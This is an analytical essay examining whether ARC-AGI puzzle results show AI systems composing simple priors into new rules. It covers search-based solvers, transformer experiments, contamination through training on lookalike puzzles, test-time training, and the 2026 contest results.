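People may also rely on language to solve the puzzles, even though the puzzles contain no words. Spelke suspects that language is what allows children to combine knowledge from different core systems, though she regards the question as open. Part of her evidence comes from a version of the duck experiment in which an adult named each object as it appeared. Infants expected two objects if they heard two different nouns, but not if they heard the same noun twice. If she is right, a person who combines number with objects to solve an ARC puzzle is relying on something beyond core knowledge.

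The premise that ARC puzzles need only core knowledge is therefore too strict. Some puzzles come close to this, but others also need exact counting and familiarity with pictures and keys. It is more accurate to say that ARC needs simple visual and numerical knowledge that nearly all adults who take it share. Since this excludes specialist knowledge, a high score can still be evidence of combining simple ideas, though infants don't have all of those ideas.

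### What machines bring to the puzzles

A machine may lack what the puzzles need. Chollet warned that systems with fewer priors than the test assumes would be at a disadvantage. Moskvichev and colleagues looked for such gaps by testing 16 concepts separately. They wrote ten puzzles for each concept, with three test inputs per puzzle, and allowed three guesses at each input.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did best on finding a centre, where it solved 33% of the inputs. It solved 13% of those about counting and 3% of those about extracting objects. The winning program from the 2020 contest, which searched through combinations of 142 hand-made grid operations, did better but was uneven. It solved 77% of the inputs about extending something to a boundary and 23% of those about copying. People averaged at least 83% on every concept. So in 2023 a system could fail an ARC puzzle because it handled one of the concepts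 poorly, whether or not it could combine them. GPT-4 also received the grids as text, which may have made objects harder to pick out.

Today's best models probably don't make their few errors because they lack priors. A system that solves 98.5% of ARC-AGI-1 almost certainly has some working equivalent of objects, counting and symmetry, though its form may differ from that in people. The system also has a great deal of other knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation found an example of this in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the standard ARC colours for these numbers, but the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the colours.

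Infants do not have that prior, and no puzzle requires it. The premise is about what a puzzle requires, but a model may use anything it has learned. Even when core knowledge is enough to solve a puzzle, as with the red and blue cells, a model that solves it may have used other knowledge.

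## Whether solving a puzzle requires composing priors

The second premise is that even a solver with every prior ARC needs would still have to compose those priors to solve the puzzles. Composition means building a new rule by combining simpler ideas, where the order or manner of combination matters. The solver must know the simpler ideas, but not the combined rule, before it sees the puzzle.

### One rule made of three operations

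Here is the intended rule of another invented puzzle, written as a short program.

```
1. Delete the smallest object.
2. Slide every object down until it meets another object or the bottom edge.
3. Turn every object that touches the bottom edge red.
```

The input below has a blue square (1), a green cell (3) and a yellow bar (4). The middle grid is the correct output. The grid on the right shows what the same three operations produce if the sliding comes before the deletion.

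```
Input          Correct output    Slide first
0 1 1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 4 0    0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 4 0    0 0 0 0 2 0       0 1 1 0 2 0
0 3 0 0 4 0    0 2 2 0 2 0       0 1 1 0 2 0
0 0 0 0 0 0    0 2 2 0 2 0       0 0 0 0 2 0
```

In the correct order, the green cell is deleted before the blue square slides, so the square reaches the bottom edge and turns red (2). If the square slides first, it lands on the green cell. Deleting the cell then leaves the square one row above the edge, and it stays blue. The three operations can be done in six orders, which give four different outputs for this input.

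A solver can get the right grid without composing anything. If it practised on puzzles with these steps in this order and stored the sequence as a single item, it may retrieve the rule. It may also interpolate between cases it knows. A system that has learned to slide objects by two cells and by four can probably slide them by three, but interpolation doesn't help it work out that the deletion has to come before the sliding.

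Blind search is harder to tell apart from composition. A program that tries sequences of operations in a fixed or random order will eventually reach the one that solves this puzzle. It starts with only the individual operations and ends up with the same rule that a thoughtful person would write down. But it doesn't use the puzzle to decide which sequences to try first. The main dispute about the second premise is whether that matters.

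### Old parts in new combinations

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two thoughts have the same parts. They held that a mind that works with structured symbols has this ability by its nature, whereas whether a neural network acquires it depends on training. Researchers have argued about systematicity in neural networks ever since.

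Chollet bases his account of intelligence on a similar idea, which he calls the "kaleidoscope hypothesis" in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He proposes that the world's endless novelty comes from recombining a fairly small number of elements, much as a kaleidoscope makes its patterns from a few glass beads. Intelligence, in his view, consists of extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them as new situations arise. He thinks classic deep-learning models extract abstractions fairly well but have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". ARC cannot show whether the hypothesis is true of the world, because its designers built the puzzles from a few elements.

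Chollet's claim about neural networks is easier to test. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests it with ARC-like puzzles that have one or two objects on a ten-by-ten grid. An object can move, rotate, reflect, extend or change colour. Its shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger one of these changes. In one set, the shape triggers a clockwise rotation, the colour a step to the right, and the neighbour an extension to the left. The solver sees 12 examples in which only one or two triggers apply, then has to predict what happens when all three apply.

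The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, on about 83,000 such sets. The triggers had different meanings in different sets, so memorising them did not help. The test sets required combinations of changes that the final questions in training had never used. With only 5.7 million parameters, the transformer clearly outperformed o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it did about as well as the winning model from ARC Prize 2024, which has 8 billion.

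A neural network can therefore recombine what it knows at test time, at least for five kinds of change on small grids, so Chollet's claim was too strong. The three language models' failure is weaker evidence about today's neural networks, because all three models date from early 2025 or before.

ARC has no such control over what solvers have seen. Its demonstration pairs also show only the complete rule, so the solver has to find the parts. Mondorf and colleagues included a version like this for comparison, in which all three examples show the complete combination. To solve such a puzzle by composition, a solver has to recognise familiar operations from their combined result, which is harder when one operation hides the effect of another. In the invented puzzle, for example, the output shows no trace of the deleted green cell.

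### How far blind search can get

Suppose a programmer writes 100 operations, such as "delete the smallest object", and a computer tries every possible chain of them. Each extra step multiplies the number of chains by 100.

| Operations in the chain | Possible programs | Time at a million programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
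| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 11.6 days |

A computer can easily try every chain of three operations for every puzzle in a contest, but not every chain of six. The success of this blind search therefore depends on how many operations the puzzles need. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two.

More than 900 teams entered the first public ARC contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022). The winning entry had 142 operations, which can form 2.9 million different chains of three, but it scored only 20%. It failed two of the paper's three example puzzles, all of which people find simple.

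The entries' combined score of 49% includes every puzzle that any entry solved, so it overstates what one program could have done. A program that pooled the entries would still have had to pick the right answer from hundreds of candidates. But the entries relied mostly on brute force, so solving almost half of the puzzles was poor evidence that a system had worked out how the parts fitted together.

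### The objection from mass trial

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ARC's format rewards this kind of search. They start from the idea that a small, finite set of grid operations can represent all of core knowledge, so every ARC rule is some combination of those operations. Each input also has exactly one correct output, so a solver can check a candidate rule on the demonstration pairs before submitting an answer. It can keep trying combinations until one passes or its computing budget runs out.

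Pfister and Jud argue that ARC is easier than most problems in two ways. First, an ARC solver never has to decide what kind of problem it faces. Someone planning a journey must decide what to compare, such as money and time, and Pfister and Jud consider this framing the harder part of much problem-solving. Second, mistakes in ARC have no consequences while the solver is still checking candidate solutions, whereas pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. They conclude that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 because its knowledge and computing power made an effective search possible, not because of intelligence.

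The claim about a small set of operations is weaker than it looks. Pfister and Jud note that some ARC puzzles use multiplication, which is not on Chollet's list. They add that a solver could derive multiplication from addition, and could derive division and prime numbers in the same way. Either a person adds each derived idea to the list, which then keeps growing, or the solver derives it by composing ideas already on the list.

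Checking candidates on the demonstration pairs is also less reliable than the argument requires. Pfister and Jud treat a rule as correct exactly when it reproduces every pair. But FairlySymbolic, Favole and colleagues' solver, often finds programs that pass this check and fail on the test input. Each program is a sequence of rules that select objects and change them. Among programs that reproduced every pair in an ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, 95% of those with one rule also solved the test, compared with 64% of those with three rules and 47% of those with four or more. Harder puzzles may need longer programs, which could explain part of the decline. But a larger space of programs also contains more that fit the pairs by accident, so searching it with more computing power finds more wrong programs as well as more right ones.

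FairlySymbolic also has to search for a way to divide each grid into objects, so part of framing an ARC problem is left to the solver. Pfister and Jud are still right that a solver always knows it is looking for a rule that turns one grid into another, and that it has examples to check its guesses against. Success at ARC is therefore evidence that a solver can compose priors under those conditions, which many practical problems lack.

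### Who did the composing

When a search through hand-written operations succeeds, the people who wrote the operations deserve some of the credit. The puzzle with the blue block takes four steps if the solver has separate operations for finding the largest object, finding the smallest, reading a colour and applying it, but only one if a programmer has supplied "give the largest object the colour of the smallest" as a single operation. The amount of composition a puzzle requires therefore depends on what the solver starts with.

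In the 2020 contest, people did much of this work before the search began. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, wrote in its retrospective *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* that participants had to code the priors by hand and often created a special programming language for the puzzles. It concluded that the contest produced no major new solutions, "just a lot of engineering to incorporate priors and do fast program search".

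Favole and colleagues report results that help separate the effect of the operations from that of the search. They used ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues' set of puzzles sorted by concept, to find what FairlySymbolic could not express, and then added the missing abilities. Its score on ConceptARC rose from 36.9% to 99.4%, and the number of puzzles it solved on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set rose from 73 to 110 out of 400. A large part of its final score therefore came from people identifying missing ideas and adding them.

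They also weakened the search to see how much it contributed. With two minutes per puzzle, the full system solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It normally improves its best programs step by step, guided by how close their outputs are to the correct ones. The researchers then replaced this process with randomly generated programs and switched off the later refinement. The system still solved 92 puzzles, so half of its successes at that time limit needed little more than a good set of operations and many random tries.

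The operations may already contain a good deal of composition. FairlySymbolic has 55 types of action, including ones that complete a symmetrical figure or construct a regular pattern. In three short runs on the training puzzles, 61% of the programs that reproduced all the demonstration pairs had at most one rule. A single rule can still be complex, such as one that selects the smallest object touching a red one and outlines it. But the programmers decided in advance that a rule would combine a selection with an action, so the solver only had to choose what to select and which action to apply.

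This problem affects language models less because nobody gives them a list of grid operations. They have to produce the steps from what they learned in training.

### How ARC-AGI-2 made search harder

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be "less brute-forcible" and built many of its puzzles around three things that AI systems found difficult. One was compositional reasoning, which here means applying several rules at once, especially rules that affect one another. The systems it tested could consistently find the rules when a puzzle had only one or very few, applied to the whole grid. In ARC-AGI-2, each step often depends on the result of the one before, so a solver cannot find the rules one at a time and add up their effects. Longer chains of steps also put many puzzles beyond blind search, because the added steps can raise the number of possible programs from a million to a trillion.

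Contextual rules make the search even larger, because a single chain of operations can't express them. Suppose objects slide down if the grid has a blue border and up if it has a red one. The program then needs a condition and a separate chain for each case. With 20 conditions to choose from and three operations in each chain, there are 20 trillion possible programs. ARC Prize found that systems tended to rely on superficial patterns in such puzzles and fail to find the principle that determines which rule applies.

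The remaining difficulty was symbolic interpretation, as in the puzzle whose legend pairs colours with numbers of holes. A programmer cannot write "two holes means red" into a list of operations, because every puzzle can have its own legend, so the solver needs a way to read the legend from the grid. Favole and colleagues found that FairlySymbolic, which had no such method, reproduced both demonstration pairs of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with a colour legend through a series of selections and recolourings unrelated to the legend.

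These changes worked well against search with hand-written operations. FairlySymbolic solved 110 of 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 (27.5%), but only 3 of 120 in ARC-AGI-2 (2.5%). The operations that its developers added after ConceptARC did not change the ARC-AGI-2 score. When they raised the time limit from 14 to 64 minutes per puzzle, the solver found programs that fitted all the demonstration pairs for ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles instead of seven, but it still got only three right.

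AlexNot, a 2026 solver with no neural network, did better with a better-guided search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes it as a minimalist experiment. AlexNot looks for short programs that account for the demonstration pairs by repeatedly altering promising ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide what it tries. It solved 16 of the 120 puzzles (13.33%) in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035.

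Case and Danger call this on par with the top three entries of the 2025 contest, which scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% according to ARC Prize. AlexNot would have come third, but the comparison slightly favors it because its developers could see the public puzzles, while the contest used private ones. A search that uses little compute can therefore solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but AlexNot failed on about seven in every eight.

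Search did far better once a language model guided it. Imbue (2026), an AI company, used a model to write a population of Python programs for each puzzle, test them on the demonstration pairs and revise the more promising ones. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this method reached 95% on the same public set. It also multiplied the score of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8 and that of Kimi K2.5 by 2.8. Python has no built-in ARC operations, so the model and the search together had to compose the solutions, unless the model had been trained on the puzzles or similar ones.

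*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* also tests whether composition was the obstacle. The survey found that, as of February 2026, scores fell two- to threefold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in generalising to new combinations. Any limit it detected was not permanent, because the drop has since almost disappeared for the best models, and GPT-6.2 scores less than three percentage points lower on the second version.

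### Puzzles that transformers fail to assemble

Some researchers expected the limit to be permanent because of how transformers work. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only about as many successive steps as it has layers. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) sorts the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles into nine types and estimates how well each type suits this design. Simple colour changes and transformations of the whole grid suit it best, followed by puzzles that combine several known operations, and then by those that involve tracing connections or repeating a step many times. Packing shapes into a space, which may require trying many arrangements, suits it worst. By the paper's count, 35.3% of the puzzles are of types that suit transformers poorly.

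To test the ranking, they used results from ViTARC, an independent project in which Li and colleagues had trained a separate transformer for each of the 400 puzzles on up to a million examples. The average success rate was 77.7% on the puzzle types that should suit transformers best and 51.9% on those that should suit them worst. The success rate on one packing puzzle was zero. Each network had so many examples of a single rule that lack of practice probably doesn't explain the difference.

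Ingram and Merritt also trained their own 1.7-million-parameter transformer on 302 of the puzzles, one at a time. On 210 of them, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the complete grids. They call this a "compositional gap", meaning that the network learned the local patterns but could not assemble them into a whole.

The figures do not establish that. In many ARC puzzles, most of the output is the same as the input. In the invented puzzle about the largest and smallest objects, only nine of the test grid's 49 cells change, so a network that copied the input would get 82% of the cells right without ever solving the puzzle. Small random errors could also leave a network with high cell accuracy but few solved puzzles. If a network gets each cell right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every cell of a 100-cell grid right only 13% of the time,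 even if it has learned the whole rule. The comparison between puzzle types is better evidence, because neither copying nor random error predicts that packing puzzles should be especially hard.

Ingram and Merritt concluded that the problem lay in the architecture and that larger models or more data would not solve it. But the small transformer that Mondorf and colleagues trained had already combined operations in ways that were not in its training data, so the architecture does not rule out composition. The fixed number of layers does limit a single pass through the network, but today's leading models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each new piece of text requires another pass, which can build on the results so far.

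### Guided search as a form of composition

These models may still be searching, since their reasoning can include ideas they try and abandon. One reply to Pfister and Jud is that composing a new rule involves this kind of search. People who solve ARC puzzles also make guesses, check them against the examples and start again. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports "refinement is intelligence" as a central theme of the 2025 contest, in which the leading systems repeatedly proposed, tested and improved their answers.

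Chollet took a similar view of o3. In an explanation quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, which are written descriptions of the steps for solving a task. In his account, each chain acts as a program that the model writes for that task, and the model recombines its knowledge in writing it. Chollet was guessing at how o3 worked, but his account shows that he sees search and composition as compatible. He does object to exhaustive search, and writes in his textbook that anyone who needs to enumerate every possible chess move to find the best one is not very intelligent.

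Blind search and composition differ in degree, depending on how much the solver's understanding of the puzzle narrows the options. If a solution chains together six operations, each chosen from 100, a blind search has a trillion possible programs to try. A solver that can tell from the grids which five operations are plausible at each step has only 15,625 to try, and one that can see the whole chain has only one.

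Guidance can also improve during the search. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, built a system that learns from its failed programs while it works on a puzzle. A program that produces the wrong grid is a correct solution to a different puzzle with that grid as its answer, so the system can train on it. The system beat pure search with the same number of attempts per puzzle, but it did not solve any of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

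On this view, the second premise is reasonable for most of ARC-AGI-2 but much weaker for ARC-AGI-1, where many puzzles take only a step or two and blind search through good operations can find the answer. But ARC scores do not show how many wrong combinations a system tried. The cost per puzzle is at best a rough guide, because a large model may cost a lot to run while trying only a few good ideas, and AlexNot can try a great many poor ones for a fraction of a cent.

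The source of the guidance also matters. In AlexNot, people wrote the pattern-matchers that suggest what to try, whereas a language model learns what is plausible from its training. If that training included thousands of ARC-like puzzles, the model may try the right program first because it has already learned the whole combination. It would then be retrieving a solution, even though the process looks like well-guided search.

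## Whether the puzzles are new to the systems that solve them

The third premise is that the combination was new to the system. If it wasn't, the system may have retrieved the rule rather than composed it. ARC Prize hides its test puzzles partly for this reason, but a hidden puzzle can still use a rule the system has already learned.

### Three kinds of exposure

In one of the invented puzzles, the solver has to delete the smallest object, slide the other objects down, and turn every object on the bottom edge red. Training could have prepared a system for this puzzle in three ways.

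The system may have seen the puzzle itself and its answer, in which case it could recall the output grid without knowing the rule. Keeping the private set secret prevents this. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk of a leak for the semi-private set.

The system may have trained on ARC's public puzzles. Some of them involve deleting, sliding or recolouring, so it would have learned the separate steps. The designers intended this kind of practice. The combination is still new unless a public puzzle uses the same three steps in the same order.

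The system may instead have trained on a huge number of similar generated puzzles, including some that used this combination or one very close to it. The rule would then be familiar even though the grids were new, so the system would have little left to work out.

The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to produce that much practice:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
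2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A checking program identifies the correct answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to them.
5. The improved model goes back to the first step.

ARC suits this loop because a computer can check an answer exactly. If a puzzle's rule exists as a short program, running the program gives the right grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes an earlier project, BARC, in which a language model wrote programs that generate puzzles. Once the loop is running, it needs no human labour, and the Foundation thinks the loop can produce millions of puzzles.

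In a rough calculation with 100 operations, there are a million possible chains of three, and three million puzzles made from randomly chosen chains would include about 95% of them. A system trained on those puzzles would probably have already practised the chain used in a hidden puzzle with a three-step rule. There are a trillion chains of six, however, and three million puzzles could include at most 0.0003% of them. A system is therefore much less likely to have practised a longer rule, provided that it has to learn each chain separately.

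These numbers overstate how much a system has to learn, because different programs often do the same thing. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 programs, no two written the same way, and rejected about 39% as duplicates. Each duplicate gave the same results as another program on a fixed set of trial grids, in most cases after allowing for rotation or reflection. A system may also be able to handle a rule that is only close to one it has practised.

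Hidden test sets don't prevent practice on lookalike puzzles, because they keep only the individual puzzles secret. The public evaluation set is so similar to the hidden one that its puzzles are a good model for lookalikes. Chollet had people write the puzzles by hand to prevent unlimited practice, but a language model can now imitate the puzzles without knowing how people made them.

The Foundation concludes that designers who want to test true generalisation will have to make their hidden puzzles different in kind from any public ones. Scores on a public set would then no longer predict scores on the hidden set.

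### What is known about the leading models

The best-documented case of training on ARC puzzles is the preview of OpenAI's o3. When ARC Prize announced the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores in late 2024, it said that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the scores came from a different set of puzzles, the semi-private set.

Three hundred puzzles are far too few to cover the possible rules, but they could have taught the model the format and the common operations. It is unclear how many points this added to the model's score, because OpenAI gave no further details and ARC Prize had not tested a version of the model without the training.

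Familiarity with public puzzles can't fully explain o3's success. The puzzles had been online since 2019, so other language models had probably seen them too. Yet according to the Foundation, models that answer without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

This comparison is less useful for judging the effect of lookalike puzzles. Developers give reasoning models extra training on worked solutions, and the loop would be part of that training. A reasoning model may therefore have practised on millions of generated puzzles that a basic model never saw.

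The evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had seen ARC material before is that it used ARC's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6, unprompted. A model matching ten colour names to ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries.

So the model had almost certainly learned ARC's colour code, from the puzzles or from code and articles about them, and had recognised the format from the digits alone. It need not have seen any hidden puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours, and the knowledge need not have raised its score, since naming a cell's colour does not help to find a puzzle's rule.

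The Foundation believes that leading reasoning models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 through dense practice on similar puzzles, and it cites the colour code as one piece of evidence. But the code supports only the much weaker claim that the models have seen public ARC material, since a model could know it after reading a few hundred puzzles or after practising on ten million.

The Foundation's belief is still reasonable, because the loop takes few resources to run and developers like to report good scores. *ARC Prize 2025* says that the organisation cannot tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or measure how much it helped. The paper also says that the models have some real fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, and that this ability lets them make use of practice puzzles that are only roughly similar to the test.

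The length of a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a puzzle is familiar to it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, which is a few sentences, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A few sentences leave little room for trial and error, so Gemini 3 Pro may have recognised a familiar type of puzzle, but it may also have found a new one easy. Deep Think's longer reasoning is also weak evidence that the puzzle was new to it. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that models on higher settings reason at greater length even when a puzzle doesn't require it.

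A convincing test would control what the system was trained on. Mondorf and colleagues did this by testing their small transformer on combinations they had kept out of its final training questions. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for a commercial model. The leading models were almost certainly trained on public puzzles and probably on similar ones, but the effect on their scores is unknown.

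### Training on the puzzle being solved

Practice before the test matters less if the system also learns during the test. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the puzzle it is solving, became the leading contest method in 2024.

The system hides the output of one pair and uses the other two as examples, which gives it a practice problem with a known answer. Doing this for each pair gives three problems. It then rotates and reflects them to make 24, and swaps colours to produce many more. It changes every grid in a problem in the same way, so each version still has a consistent rule. If objects slide down in the original, they slide sideways in every pair after a quarter turn.

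The system trains briefly on these problems and then attempts the real test input. A team called the ARChitects added an efficient way to generate and choose answers. Their system built candidate grids piece by piece and dropped any whose probability fell below a cutoff. It then computed the probability of each finished candidate in several orientations and favored those that were likely in all of them. It scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024.

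This is learning on the fly in the sense that the new information comes from the puzzle at hand. But the model has already trained on many other puzzles, and the brief extra training may only help it select a rule it knows.

NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 contest, combined test-time training with extensive earlier training. NVIDIA explains that long reasoning by a large language model would not fit within the contest's time limit. The team therefore moved the complex reasoning into the preparation of synthetic (computer-generated) puzzles and trained small models on them. The main model had four billion parameters. NVARC's published code and data include 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered versions of existing puzzles.

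NVARC scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Its team had deliberately trained it on 3.2 million similar puzzles, so millions of practice puzzles are not enough by themselves to beat ARC-AGI-2, at least for a model of this size. But many of the practice puzzles were rotated or recoloured versions of others, so they covered far fewer than 3.2 million rules. A large company could generate puzzles with a wider variety of rules.

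Nguyen and Trinh tested whether further synthetic puzzles would help. They started with NVARC's released model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. More training on 1,920 records of real puzzles raised the average to 31.72%. They then added puzzles from a collection of 95,993 that they had generated from 12,000 rules, but this never improved on the model given more training on real puzzles alone.

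They made the collection with unusual care. The grids in each puzzle had to rule out the most similar competing rules they had listed, and 12 shortcut programs, such as ones that copied the input or swapped one colour, had to fail. But the puzzles did not look much like ARC's. The output had the same dimensions as the input in only 10.2% of pairs, against 69.8% in ARC's public evaluation set. The typical input was twice as large, and each input had a key in its border showing the role of each colour.

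The result fits the Foundation's view that practice prepares a system for a test only if it resembles the test. Alternatively, NVARC's model may already have learned most of what it could from synthetic puzzles. A small effect would also be hard to detect, because scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.94 percentage points.

### Networks that learn only from ARC puzzles

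Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown training data by starting with an untrained network. The networks described here have read no text and have trained only on ARC puzzles and, in some cases, a few related puzzles. If such a network solves a puzzle, it can't be because it trained on millions of similar ones.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is the purest example. For each puzzle, it trains a new network with only 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that a rule that explains them takes less space than a list of their cells. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

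The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, has 27 million parameters and two linked modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other. Its developers attributed its ability to this hierarchy. ARC Prize examined the claim in an August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced the hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the results hardly changed. A loop in which the model repeatedly revised its own answer helped more.

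ARC Prize also retrained HRM without the separate practice puzzles, using only the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it would have to solve. Its score on the public evaluation set fell from 41% to 31%, so it kept about three quarters of its score without the practice puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly memorised solutions to the particular puzzles in the evaluation and gained little from training on the practice puzzles.

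"Memorised" could mislead here, because HRM's training data did not include the test outputs. HRM fitted its weights to each puzzle's demonstration pairs and then applied them to a new input, which is much closer to working out a rule than to recalling an answer.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, revises its answers as HRM does, but without the hierarchy. Its single network has seven million parameters and stores a current answer and a set of working notes in numerical form. The network updates the notes several times, then uses them to update the answer, and can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. TRM did better than HRM, scoring 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

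Vakde got almost the same results, 44% and 7%, with a small transformer that he trained in an hour and a half. He avoided synthetic puzzles because he wanted to find out how much a network could learn from very few examples.

| System | What the network learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | Practice and test puzzles together | 32% | 2% |
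| TRM | Practice and test puzzles together | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Practice and test puzzles together | 44% | 7% |

The HRM scores in the table come from the semi-private sets, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

### Whether learning from all the test puzzles at once counts

HRM, TRM and Vakde's transformer train on many puzzles at once, including those in the test. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how this works for HRM-type networks. The system turns each demonstration pair into a separate training example and attaches a label for its puzzle. The label is a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. During testing, the network receives only the test input and the label, without the demonstration pairs, so all its information about that puzzle's rule has to be in its weights and the label.

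CompressARC fits a network to each puzzle using only that puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* also describes HRM and TRM this way, but inaccurately. They share weights across puzzles, so they can learn an operation from one test puzzle and use it on another.

Suppose one test puzzle requires deleting the smallest object and then sliding the rest down, and another requires the same two steps and then turning some objects red. A network that trains on both can learn the shared steps from twice as many examples. When it answers the longer puzzle, the combination of the first two steps may no longer be new to it.

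There is still a good case for calling this learning on the fly. The network starts with no knowledge, never sees the correct test outputs, and can do all its training after the puzzles arrive. People also carry what they learn from one puzzle to the next, so someone who has just solved a sliding puzzle will recognise the next one faster.

But a person usually sees the puzzles one at a time and can solve the first without having seen the last. A network of this kind trains on the whole batch before it answers any puzzle, and it would need further training to get a label for a puzzle added later. Only CompressARC clearly fits the strict meaning of the term, in which a solver builds the rule while working on the task at hand. The others learn during the test, but not separately for each puzzle.

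It is hard to say how much the difference matters. CompressARC's score is less than half of TRM's, which suggests that learning across puzzles helps a great deal, but the two networks differ in many other ways. ARC Prize's experiment with HRM does not settle the question either, because ARC Prize removed the practice puzzles but still trained HRM on all the test puzzles together. A fairer comparison would give TRM the test puzzles one at a time and restore its original weights after each.

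Even on the loose meaning, these networks are useful evidence for the third premise, because they show that a system can solve over 40% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles after training on a total of only about a thousand puzzles. Vakde adds that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the evaluation puzzles are new mainly in how they combine those concepts. The same networks solve fewer than one in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the combinations are longer.

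### The 2026 contest

For most of ARC's history, only systems whose training was unknown scored high. That partly changed with the 2026 contest, in which four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second to Yi-Chia Chen, whose system scored 91.25%.

Each system had to run without internet access on four modest graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, according to Nguyen and Trinh, who also developed systems for these conditions. It had at most 12 hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. In the Foundation's trials, people took about five minutes on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

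A leak is very unlikely to explain Chen's result, because the private set is secret. Repeated feedback is also unlikely to explain it. Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs on the semi-private set, but the final ranking used the private set.

Offline scores are better protected against leaks than commercial models' scores, but they may depend just as much on practice with generated lookalike puzzles. Because the contest allows little time for reasoning, teams have a strong reason to do as much of the work as possible beforehand, as NVARC did in 2025. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but this description is too general to show whether the winning systems worked out the rules on the spot or had practised most of them.

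Nguyen and Trinh describe their own systems in much more detail. The best one scored 56.67% on the semi-private set using an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that can write programs and check them on the demonstration pairs. The model consists of many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Nguyen and Trinh removed over 40% of the experts to free enough memory for the model to work on more puzzles at once.

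Using another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, they ran a small version of the loop that the Foundation describes. They had the model attempt puzzles with known answers, kept 1,036 pieces of reasoning that ended in the right grid, and trained the model on them. They also changed how it worked through the puzzles, so that it made a long first attempt at every puzzle before retrying any and wrote a Python program to check each answer.

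The system's score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain to better use of time. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model with no time limit, so the improved system did about as well under the contest's limits as the original did without them. Training on a thousand pieces of its own reasoning does not seem to have taught the model many new rules, though repeating the process over millions of puzzles might.

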